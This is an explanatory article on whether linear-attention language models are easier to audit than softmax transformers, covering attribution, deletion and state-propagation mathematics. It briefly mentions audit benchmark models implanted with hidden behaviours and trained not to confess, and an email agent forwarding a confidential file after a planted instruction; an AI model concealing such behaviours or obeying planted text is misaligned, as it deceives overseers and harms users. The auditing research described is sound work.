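# Are language models with linear attention easier to audit than softmax transformers?

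## Softmax attention, linear attention and what it means to audit a model

A language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Most large models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which softmax attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. Engineers developed linear attention as a replacement that saves memory and computing time on long texts. It leaves out one nonlinear step, the softmax, so the layer can sum the whole past into one matrix of fixed size instead of keeping a separate record of every word. Some researchers now hope that models with linear attention are also easier to audit, which means examining a model for hidden or unsafe behaviour and finding out why it did what it did. Others doubt it, and they disagree over details of how the two kinds of layer work.

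### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in a way still common among interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks. In this description, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer calculates something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The model uses the final vector to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

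An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (called neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Linear attention leaves the MLP layers unchanged. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLP layers than attention layers, and most of their analysis concerns small models that have no MLP layers.

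The newest designs also complicate the residual stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose residual stream has four parallel branches. The Qwen Team, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, develops the models that come up most often in this dispute.

### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's residual-stream vector $x_t$ (the $t$ counts positions in the text) by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The layer compares the query of the current token with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and the comparison fixes how much of each token's value goes into the output. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, write the whole operation in a form equivalent to this:

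$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

$o_t$ is the output at position $t$. The dot product $q_t^\top k_i$ is a number that is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights $a_{t,i}$ sum to one. These two steps are the softmax, and they make the output a weighted average of the values. A real layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices and adds up their results.

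Softmax attention weights sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the current query scores 2 against one earlier token and 0 against another, after scaling. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the text also contains a third token that scores 2, the weights become about 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The first token's weight almost halves, even though its score is unchanged.

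The layer needs the keys and values of every earlier token to calculate each new output. It stores them in the KV cache, which has one entry per token and so grows with the text. The layer compares each new token with everything before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

### Taking the softmax out

Without the exponential and the division, the weight on an earlier token is just the dot product of its key with the query. (The constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ can go too, since the learned matrices can absorb it.) The sum then allows a rearrangement that the softmax blocks:

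$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i^\top q_t)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}k_iv_i^\top\Big)^{\!\top}q_t$$

The large bracket does not contain the query. A layer can therefore build it up token by token and use it for every later query. With the name $S_t$ for the bracket, the layer becomes

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

The term $k_tv_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value. Each cell is the product of its key entry and its value entry. This matrix is called the write, and it is the change that one token makes to the memory. The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state, which starts as all zeros. If keys and values have 128 entries each, the state holds 16,384 numbers, whether the model has processed ten tokens or a million.

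*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) derived this form and showed that it matches, apart from some details, a kind of network that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. Other versions of linear attention apply an extra function to queries and keys, or keep a denominator. The state above follows the Qwen Team's orientation, while the academic papers mostly use its transpose.

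Because linear attention stores tokens in a state of constant size, their values can interfere with each other. Suppose the state holds two tokens whose keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. A query equal to the first key should return $v_1$, but it returns $v_1+0.6\,v_2$. Values stay unmixed only if their keys have a dot product of zero with each other, and a space of $d_k$ dimensions can hold at most $d_k$ such keys. Schlag and colleagues concluded that a state must return mixed values once it holds more than $d_k$ associations, which limits exact recall from long texts. Softmax attention also mixes values, but its exponential can push the weight of a poorly matching token close to zero.

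### The delta rule and Gated DeltaNet

The same 2021 paper proposed a remedy, an adaptation of a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Before writing, the layer reads out the value that the state already returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\big(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

In this equation, $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the old value for the key, and the bracket is the correction, or delta. The layer calculates the write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. The state is unchanged when $\beta_t=0$, and the old value is completely replaced when $\beta_t=1$ and the key has length 1.

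Suppose again that the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, and that both writes are at full strength. After the first token, the state already returns $0.6\,v_1$ for the second key, so the layer writes $v_2-0.6\,v_1$ under that key. A query equal to the second key then returns exactly $v_2$. A query equal to the first key returns $0.64\,v_1+0.6\,v_2$, so the first value is still mixed with the second and has less weight than before. Unlike in plain linear attention, the second token's write depends on what the first token left in the state.

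That dependence made models that used the rule slow to train, because each write had to wait for the previous one. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a way to process a text in chunks on modern hardware. They used it to train a delta-rule model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

The delta rule edits one association at a time, and it has no quick way to clear the state when the text moves on to something else. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a learned gate $\alpha_t$ for this purpose. The resulting layer is Gated DeltaNet:

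$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$$

$S_{t-1}$ is the old state, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The matrix $k_tk_t^\top$ picks out the part of the old state that lies along the new key, so the bracket removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of that part and keeps the rest. The gate $\alpha_t$, also between 0 and 1, scales down the whole old state. The last term writes the new value at strength $\beta_t$. The layer follows the ordinary delta rule when $\alpha_t$ is near 1 and erases the old state when $\alpha_t$ is near 0. If the gate stays at 0.99, it alone shrinks a token's write to about 37 per cent of its original size after 100 more tokens.

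The update is linear in the old state and in the new value, but much of the layer around it is nonlinear. In the Qwen Team's version, queries, keys and values first go through a short convolution, which blends each token with the few tokens just before it, and then through a nonlinear function. The layer rescales queries and keys to length 1. It calculates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ with nonlinear functions of the residual stream, then normalises the state's output and multiplies it by another gate. Any exact calculation with the formula therefore takes the keys, values and gates as given, and does not show how an earlier layer shaped them.

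Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 are related to Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 decays its state and adds each new write without first correcting it, so its update rule is $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$. RWKV-7 comes from a separate line of recurrent language models, but its tokens also write matrix-shaped updates into a state, as Young (2026) notes in *WriteSAE*.

### Hybrid models

Most large models with linear attention layers are hybrids that also use softmax attention. A softmax layer can go back to one particular earlier token, which a linear layer's fixed-size state cannot always recover exactly. *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient architectures, distinguishes hybrids that mix the two mechanisms inside one layer from hybrids that assign them to different layers.

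Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models put softmax and linear attention in different layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*), so 24 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers have a recurrent state and the other 8 have a KV cache. Falcon-H1, another open model, runs attention and a Mamba component side by side within each block.

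An auditor of a hybrid model therefore has to examine two kinds of memory, which allow different operations. *TokenGate* (2026) presents a method for dropping unimportant tokens from long prompts. In Qwen3.5, the method can remove a token's entry from a softmax layer's KV cache, but it can't remove a token from a finished recurrent state, which summarises all the tokens in one matrix. A Gated DeltaNet layer also has no attention weights to inspect.

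### What auditors look for

Auditing a model means examining it, with or without access to its internals, for hidden aims, unsafe behaviour or misreported reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends the term to checks of the developer's own practices and safety claims, but reserves it for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the first definition. It deals with alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours, and provides 56 language models for auditors to practise on. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. The auditor has to work out which behaviour was implanted.

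Auditors differ widely in how much of a model they can see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, arrange access on a scale that runs from the model's replies alone to the probabilities behind them and then to the hidden layers, one by one. One of their test questions is whether a given reply is a lie. An auditor can try to answer it from the text of the reply or from the model's internals, and the type of attention layer directly affects only the second approach.

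In many audits, the auditor has to find out what caused a model to act as it did. Suppose a company lets a model manage its email, and the model forwards a confidential file to a stranger. The prompt contained the company's standing instructions, a request from an employee and the text of forty messages. The auditor wants to know which sentence in the prompt made the model forward the file. If the sentence was in one of the messages, somebody probably planted an instruction. If it was in the standing instructions, the company has to rewrite them. If no sentence had much effect, the auditor has to look for the cause in the model's training.

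### Attribution, deletion and patching

Attribution means dividing an output, or a change in an output, among the inputs or components that produced it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method that works on both softmax and Gated DeltaNet layers. The method replaces the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-text marker, measures how the log-probability of the original response changes, and divides that change among the replaced tokens. A token's share is positive if it supported the response and negative if it counted against it. In one example, the passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question refers to "the author of the play". A useful attribution has to cover both names and the phrase that determines which one is meant.

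The shares in *DeltaTrace* add up to the measured difference with no remainder, which makes it an exact attribution, but other shares can add up to the same total. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so the product rises by 1.3. The change in the value alone adds 0.4, the change in the weight alone adds 0.3, and the two changing together add the other 0.6. Liang and colleagues split such joint terms evenly, which gives 0.7 to the value and 0.6 to the weight. Giving the whole joint term to the value would produce shares of 1.0 and 0.3, which also add up to 1.3.

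The deletion effect of an input is how much removing that input changes the output. It can differ greatly from the input's attributed share. In the softmax example above, two tokens had weights of 0.47 each. If both carry the same value, each supplies nearly half of the output. But deleting one raises the other's weight to 0.88, so the total weight on that value falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. A prompt that gives the same instruction twice can mislead a deletion test in the same way. Either copy is enough, so removing one seems to show that it did nothing.

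In activation patching, a researcher replaces a value inside the model with the corresponding value from another run and observes how the output changes. Afendulev and colleagues did a coarse version of this with hybrids. They prepared two prompts, each with its own small dictionary and instruction about which language to answer in, and combined the KV cache from the first with the recurrent state from the second. The model's answer contained the dictionary entry from the first prompt, in the language the second asked for. Because they intervened, they could conclude that the two memories cause different parts of the answer, which a correlation would not have shown.

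### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An auditor who has located a cause in the network still has to work out what it means. A single number inside a model seldom corresponds to anything a person can name, partly because of superposition. The network stores more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. As a rough measure of this crowding, Elhage and colleagues noted that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Overlapping keys in a recurrent state cause a similar difficulty, with tokens in place of features.

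The usual tool against superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to describe a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. An auditor can look at the passages in which a feature is active and try to name the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues include sparse autoencoders among the tools they give an automated auditor. Ordinary sparse autoencoders describe vectors, so they do not fit the matrix that a token writes into a recurrent state. Young therefore built a version whose features are matrices.

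### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the memory in softmax attention or the one in linear attention gives an auditor more to work with. Some favour linear attention because, once the keys, values and gates are known, a formula gives the contribution of any earlier token to any later output of the layer. Defenders of softmax attention reply that it keeps a separate key and value for every token and produces a weight for each that a person can read directly, whereas linear attention's recurrent state blends the tokens together. Others think the choice of attention layer makes little difference as long as there are nonlinear MLP layers between the attention layers, and they would like to replace those MLP layers as well. It is also unclear how much today's audits depend on looking inside a model, and whether a developer who chooses an architecture for speed and capability would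 consider how easily others can inspect it.

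## The case that linear structure lets an auditor calculate each token's effect

Researchers who expect linear attention to help auditors start from the fact that each output of a plain linear attention layer is a sum with one term per token, $o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i^\top q_t)\,v_i$. With the delta rule, the output can also be written as such a sum after a few lines of algebra, even though each write depends on the previous state.

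### Unrolling the gated delta rule

The Gated DeltaNet update is easier to handle with one extra symbol, $A_t$, for the matrix that fades the old state and erases part of it:

$$S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top,\qquad A_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$$

The layer's output is $o_t=S_t^\top q_t$. Putting the update into this expression splits the output in two:

$$o_t=\beta_t(k_t^\top q_t)\,v_t+S_{t-1}^\top(A_tq_t)$$

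The first term comes from the newest token. The rest is again a state multiplied by a vector, but with the previous state, and with $A_tq_t$ in place of $q_t$. The same step therefore works on the rest, and on what is left after that, back to the beginning of the text, where the state is zero. With the names $r_t=q_t$ and

$$r_{i-1}=\alpha_i(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top)\,r_i$$

the whole output becomes

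$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\beta_i\,(k_i^\top r_i)\,v_i$$

Token $i$ has weight $w_i=\beta_i\,k_i^\top r_i$ and contributes $w_iv_i$ to the output. These contributions add up to the output with no remainder, so the attribution is exact.

To get the weights, an auditor sets $r_i$ to the query at the last token and works backwards through the text. At each token, the auditor multiplies the dot product of $r_i$ and the key by $\beta_i$ to get the weight $w_i$, then subtracts $w_ik_i$ from $r_i$ and scales the result by $\alpha_i$ to get $r_{i-1}$. The subtraction is needed because the token's write erased part of what older tokens had stored along its key, and those tokens should get no credit for the erased part. With keys of 128 entries, each step takes about 400 multiplications. One backward sweep gives every token's share of one output of one head, and each additional output needs its own sweep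 because it starts from a different query.

In the Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues unrolled the recurrence in much the same way, but they did it to train the layer efficiently. *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2025) later gave the weight of an earlier token in eight kinds of layer, including Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention. All eight produce a weighted sum of past values. In Mamba-2, the weight is the dot product of key and query, multiplied by the write's scale and by all the later gates. The delta rule needs the full sweep because every later key can change the direction of $r$ as well as its length. The analysis in *Design Principles* covers only single layers.

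The output is a vector, and an auditor will usually care about one direction in it, such as the one that raises the score of a particular next token. The dot product of each token's share with that direction is a number, positive or negative, and the auditor can add these numbers by sentence. For the model that forwarded a confidential file, the auditor would start from the position where the model produced the stranger's address. A sweep for each recurrent head would then give totals for the standing instructions, the employee's request and each of the forty messages.

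### Following a change to the state

The same matrices determine what happens to a change in the memory. Suppose somebody adds a matrix $\delta S_i$ to the state just after token $i$. It might be a rounding error or a deliberate edit, or it might cancel the write of one token. Every later token adds the same write $\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ to the altered state as to the original one. The writes cancel in the difference between the two, and only the multiplications remain:

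$$\delta S_t=A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1}\,\delta S_i,\qquad \delta o_t=\delta S_i^\top r_i$$

The model already computed everything in these matrices during the original run, so the auditor can calculate the later effect inside the layer without running the model again. An auditor who has kept the vectors $r_i$ from the backward sweep needs only one more multiplication for each change.

Young derived this rule for Gated DeltaNet and then simplified it. If later keys seldom point in the direction of a change, later tokens erase almost none of it, and the product of matrices reduces to the product of the gates. The effect on a candidate next token's score is then roughly the product of the accumulated gates, the match between the query and the change, and the match between the changed value and the token's output vector. Young's tests support this simplification in one head of a small Qwen model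 but not in a larger one.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the same rule in *STEPQuant* while trying to store the recurrent state with 4 or 6 bits per number instead of 32. Each rounding error stays in the state, and later updates act on it. They proved that, for identical inputs and gates, an update cannot make an existing error larger. The update shrinks the part of the error that lies along the current key, but only the gate reduces the part at right angles to that key, which can last for many steps when the gate stays close to 1. Across 2,304 recurrent heads in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, they found that heads with longer memories tended to accumulate larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80.

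Their method also uses $A_tq_t$, the vector that the first step of the backward sweep produces. They ranked the rows of each state by the average squared size of the matching entry in this vector, then rounded one group of rows at a time to 4 bits. Rounding the high-ranked rows generally harmed the model's predictions more than rounding the low-ranked rows did. This is modest but useful evidence for the auditor's case, because the calculation identifies parts of the memory that matter to the whole model, not only to the layer's own output.

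### What an auditor would do with it

In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) connects the arithmetic with auditing most directly. Kathleen is a small byte-level language model without softmax attention. Fountzoulas gave it an additive memory in which each write binds a key to the byte that follows it. The test texts each contained five facts, each a short key and a short value, hidden among filler words. To delete one fact, Fountzoulas recalculated its writes from the text and subtracted them from the memory. The model's accuracy on that fact fell from 82.5 to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the other four stayed at about 84 per cent.

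The same subtraction can attribute each byte of output to a fact. Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn and measured how much this lowered the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the byte the model had produced. For every correct byte, removing the fact it belonged to caused the largest drop. Such a model could print a record next to each output byte, such as "notebook, fact #2, written at position 255, logit drop 1.1". Fountzoulas argues that maps of attention weights approximate this record but cannot guarantee it. The paper also relates the subtraction to the right to erasure in European data protection law.

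These tests don't justify expecting the same from a large hybrid. The models tested have only 0.2 to 0.5 million parameters. The notebook's keys are fixed random vectors that depend only on the last seven bytes, so removing one fact cannot change the keys of another fact elsewhere in the text. The notebook adds its result directly to the output scores, with no layers in between. A Gated DeltaNet layer in a Qwen model has none of these properties. When Fountzoulas attached the notebook to a model that works with whole words, it brought little or no benefit.

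Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, rewrite Mamba, RWKV and similar layers as attention matrices, which lets existing explanation methods work on them. They expect this to help people manage these models' robustness, bias, fairness and safety.

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) considers a narrower task, checking whether an assistant has forgotten something. In its opening example, a physician tells an assistant that a patient has a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia. Tests later rule it out, and the physician asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis but keep the rest of the discussion. The assistant might stop mentioning pneumonia while its recurrent state still reflects the diagnosis. An auditor with access to the state could compare it with the state the same model would have built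 if the physician had never mentioned pneumonia. The propagation rule suggests a way to obtain that second state with little compute. The operator saves the change that the diagnosis made to the state, carries it forward through the later updates, and subtracts it from the final state.

### One example in three designs

That plan assumes that subtracting a token's contribution gives the same result as leaving the token out. A small example shows when this is true. A layer reads two tokens, the first with key $(1,0)$ and value 1, and the second with key $(0.6,0.8)$ and value 2. A later query $(1,0)$ reads the memory. To keep the numbers simple, nothing decays ($\alpha=1$), every write has full strength ($\beta=1$), the softmax scores are unscaled, and the token that supplies the query writes nothing.

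Plain linear attention multiplies each token's value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds the results. With values of 1 and 2 and dot products of 1 and 0.6, the tokens' shares are 1 and 1.2, and the output is 2.2. Deleting the first token would lower the output by 1, and deleting the second would lower it by 1.2, so each token's deletion effect equals its share.

For the delta rule, the backward sweep starts with $r_2=(1,0)$. The second token's weight is 0.6 and its share is 1.2. Subtracting $0.6\times(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $r_1=(0.64,-0.48)$, so the first token's weight and share are both 0.64, and the output is 1.84. Without the second token, the output would be 1. Deleting that token lowers the output by only 0.84, although its share is 1.2, because the deletion also restores the 0.36 that the token had erased from the first token's share.

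Softmax attention turns the scores 1 and 0.6 into weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying these by the tokens' values, 1 and 2, gives shares of 0.60 and 0.80, which add up to an output of 1.40. If the first token is removed, the second gets all the weight and the output rises to 2. So the first token lowered the output by 0.60, even though its share was plus 0.60.

| Layer | Output | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Change if token 1 goes | Change if token 2 goes |
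|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 2.2 | 1 | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Delta rule | 1.84 | 0.64 | 1.2 | −0.64 | −0.84 |
| Softmax attention | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.60 | −0.40 |

The entry −0.48 in $r_1$ shows that a token can affect the output even when its key is at right angles to the query. If the first token's key were $(0,1)$, plain linear attention would give that token zero weight. The delta rule would give it a weight of −0.48, because the second token's correction subtracts part of the first token's value, and the query retrieves that correction. An auditor who only compared keys with the query would miss this effect.

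### Why shares and deletion effects come apart

An auditor who wants to know whether the model would have forwarded the file without a certain sentence needs the deletion effect, because shares only divide up the output that the layer actually produced.

Under the delta rule without decay, the backward sweep gives both numbers. Removing token $i$ removes the difference that it wrote, $v_i-\hat v_i$, where $\hat v_i=S_{i-1}^\top k_i$ is the old value for its key. With the other tokens' keys and write strengths unchanged, the output falls by

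$$w_i\,(v_i-\hat v_i)$$

while the share is $w_iv_i$. In the example, the deletion effect of the second token is $0.6\times(2-0.6)=0.84$. The two numbers agree for the first token, because the state was still empty when that token wrote to it.

A gate adds another difference. If token $i$ also faded the state by a factor $\alpha_i$, deleting it cancels the fading, so the values of all older tokens come back a little stronger. This affects Mamba-2 too, even though it has no erasure. In softmax attention, removing token $i$ lowers the output by its weight times the difference between $v_i$ and the output without it. This amount is negative if the output without the token is higher than $v_i$. In plain linear attention, a token only adds to the sum, so its exact share equals its deletion effect. This is the only design considered here where the two are always equal, but developers have largely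 abandoned it because, as Yang and colleagues note, it performs much worse than transformers at language modelling.

A repeated instruction can mislead an auditor who relies on shares, just as it can mislead one who relies on deletion tests. If both copies write the same value under the same key at full strength, the second write replaces the first, so the delta rule gives the second copy the whole share and the first copy none. An auditor who looked only at the shares would blame the second copy, and one who looked only at single deletions would conclude that neither mattered.

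A later instruction can also contradict an earlier one. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the delta rule matches the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory in which animals learn from prediction errors. Qiao trained small models on a general association task, then paired a cue with one outcome and later with another. The delta-rule model kept 0.065 of the first association, compared with 0.689 for the model with additive linear attention and 0.676 for the softmax model. So an early instruction can have a share near zero in a delta-rule layer because a later token overwrote it, rather than because the layer failed to store it. To tell which happened, the auditor has to read the state as it was before the later token.

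### What the calculation holds fixed

All these formulas take the keys, values, queries and gates as given, although the model calculates them with nonlinear steps. In Qwen3.5, for example, $\beta_t$ comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The gate $\alpha_t$ comes from an exponential of another nonlinear function, as Young explains. Changing one word early in the text can therefore change the keys and gates of every later token.

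Auditors need the same caution with the values. In the first layer, a token's value depends on that token and a few before it. By the tenth layer, earlier layers have added information from other tokens to the residual stream at that position. The share then measures the position's contribution, and an auditor who reads it as the word's effect may misidentify the source of the information.

An auditor can extend the sum back to the layer's input by holding more values fixed, as Zimerman and colleagues do for Mamba-2. The short convolution is already linear. The nonlinear function after it, SiLU, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so fixing the sigmoid's value turns it into multiplication by a fixed number. The output gate and the normalisation can be treated the same way. The result is one matrix that turns the layer's input into its output, but it is correct only for the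 input that produced it.

Other networks also become linear when enough factors are held fixed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reproduces the predicted output vector of complete softmax transformers as a linear system for one given input, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. This exactness is therefore not unique to linear attention. However, linear attention's memory update is linear even when the state is not held fixed, so an auditor can follow a change to the memory from one token to the next. Liang and colleagues' method avoids fixing some of the factors by passing contributions backward through the memory updates and assigning part of them to the keys and gates.

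Ramesh worked out exactly what goes wrong when the later inputs do change. Take one run with the record that a user wants deleted and one run without it, and mark them $+$ and $-$. Let $\Delta_\tau$ be the difference between their states just after the record, and let $b_t=\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ be the write at each later step. The difference at the end of the text is

$$\Delta_T=A_T^+\cdots A_{\tau+1}^+\,\Delta_\tau+\sum_{s=\tau+1}^{T}A_T^+\cdots A_{s+1}^+\,F_s$$

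with

$$F_s=(A_s^+-A_s^-)\,S_{s-1}^-+(b_s^+-b_s^-)$$

The first term is the original change, carried forward as before. The $F_s$ terms, which Ramesh calls forcing, are the new differences that arise because later tokens have different keys, values and gates when the record is present. In the medical example, the physician might ask for a summary of the case before asking the assistant to forget the diagnosis. The request doesn't mention pneumonia, but the model processes it with a memory that already contains the diagnosis. Subtracting the carried change gives the right state if and only if the forcing terms add up to zero.

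Ramesh tested this on Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters. Its 20 recurrent layers use a delta rule with a separate gate for each entry of the key, and the other 7 layers use a form of softmax attention. With the later inputs frozen, the change the formula carried forward matched the record's effect on the state to within a relative error of 0.0000061.

Subtracting the carried change did little when the model recalculated its inputs without the record. Across 36 comparisons with about 180 tokens of later text, the record's effect had a median size of 15.0 per cent of the state's, and the subtraction left 12.6 per cent. In a larger test, the corresponding figures after 4,096 tokens were 4.5 and 4.4 per cent. The later tokens' values differed between the two runs by a median of about 25 per cent, and their gates by only 2.5 per cent. The first layer was an exception because its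 inputs were unchanged, so there was no forcing. Deeper layers take their inputs from other layers, so those inputs can change.

Ramesh also points out that an auditor cannot use the criterion as a shortcut. Checking whether the forcing terms cancel requires the states of the run without the record, and an auditor who has those no longer needs the correction. Even the frozen calculation has a price. The model normally discards old keys and gates from its recurrent layers, so somebody has to save them. In Ramesh's implementation they took up 481 kibibytes per token, and a log of about 88 tokens was already larger than a complete copy of the recurrent and convolution state. Carrying the change forward took 9.4 milliseconds per token, while simply processing the text again took 1.32. (A backward sweep for one output would be lighter, since it carries a vector and not a whole matrix.)

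Ramesh instead recommends saving a checkpoint from before the record and rerunning the model on the remaining text. In all 80 test conversations, this reproduced the active memory and next-token scores of a run that had never included the record. An auditor could do the same with a softmax transformer by going back to an earlier KV cache.

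## The case that softmax attention is at least as easy to audit

### A separate entry for every token

An auditor can rerun a model from a saved KV cache or a saved recurrent state, but only the cache keeps a separate entry for each token. Each head's cache holds one key and one value per token, so the auditor can look up the entry for token 250, compare its key with a query, or delete it. A recurrent state combines its writes, so different texts can leave the same state. Suppose one text leaves two writes, the first with key $(1,0)$ and value 1, the second with key $(0,1)$ and value 2. Another text leaves a single write with key $(0.447,0.894)$ and value 2.236. Apart from rounding, both states are $(1,2)$, so nobody can tell from the state which text the layer processed. The KV caches would differ, because one would have two entries and the other only one.

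The backward sweep that attributes a recurrent layer's output to tokens avoids this problem by using the saved keys, values and gates instead of the final state. These amount to a KV cache with a few extra numbers. Defenders of softmax attention can fairly reply that a recurrent layer becomes easy to audit once its operator saves the record that a softmax layer keeps anyway. That record is large. With keys and values of 128 entries each, a softmax head stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the 16,384 numbers in a recurrent head's state after 64 tokens.

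Softmax weights are also easier to read than the weights in a linear attention layer, which can be negative. Sieber and colleagues give a geometric reason why softmax weights may be more selective. The exponential is close to zero over a wide range of scores, so a model has many ways to ignore a token. A linear weight is zero only if the query is exactly perpendicular to the key (as later updates have changed it). Their proof is about how many parameter settings would suppress a token, and does not show that training finds them.

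As a rough illustration, suppose one token scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens score 0. Softmax attention gives the first token about 96 per cent of the weight. In plain linear attention, a thousand random keys of length 1 and 128 entries would each have a dot product with the query of about 0.09, positive or negative. If all the values are unrelated and equally long, these keys' contributions add up to a vector nearly three times as long as the value the query was meant to retrieve. The delta rule and the gate both limit this build-up, but an auditor may still have to examine many small contributions that partly cancel.

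### An exchange on LessWrong

Participants on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, debated the question in 2026, prompted by *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model uses Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, and a new technique called Attention Residuals. Moonshot AI's paper *Attention Residuals* compares summing layer outputs in the residual stream to how a recurrent network compresses a text over time. The technique replaces the sum with attention over the outputs of earlier layers.

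One commenter expected the technique to make models more interpretable, since attention patterns are among the few numbers inside a model that people can read directly. Another saw a major disadvantage, because the model would no longer have a single residual stream through which everything important has to pass. There was also doubt about how much anyone could learn from the new weights. A person can read the words that an attention weight connects, but learns much less from knowing that layer 52 attends to the output of layer 18.

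A participant then asked whether Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are more or less interpretable than softmax attention. They leaned towards softmax attention being more interpretable, because its KV cache is already divided into parts, whereas a recurrent layer holds comparable information in one matrix with heavy superposition. Another participant replied that it isn't known which is more interpretable, and that researchers have worked much more on softmax attention. They added that keys and values are not bottlenecks in the way the residual stream is, unless one counts the entire KV cache.

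These were passing remarks with no experiment behind them, but the point about bottlenecks matters. Researchers like the residual stream because it must contain whatever the later layers use, even though it is full of superposition. A recurrent state has the same advantage across time, because it holds everything the layer can use from the past, apart from the few tokens still in its short convolution. If two texts leave identical states, as in the earlier example, the layer will treat every later query identically, so the lost distinction can't affect what it does next. An auditor may therefore prefer the state for checking what past information the layer can still use, but will prefer the cache for tracing where that information came from, although cache entries, like the shares in a linear layer, belong to positions and not to words. In a hybrid, the bottleneck is incomplete because information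 can also travel through the softmax layers.

### Softmax attention is linear once its weights are fixed

The formulas for linear attention take the keys, queries and gates as given. Softmax attention becomes just as simple under the same treatment. If an auditor records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed, the layer's output is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,W_V\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector that the layer reads at position $i$ and $W_V$ is the learned matrix that turns it into a value. The output is linear in every $x_i$. The auditor can read off each position's share, and can divide that share further among the earlier layers that wrote to the position.

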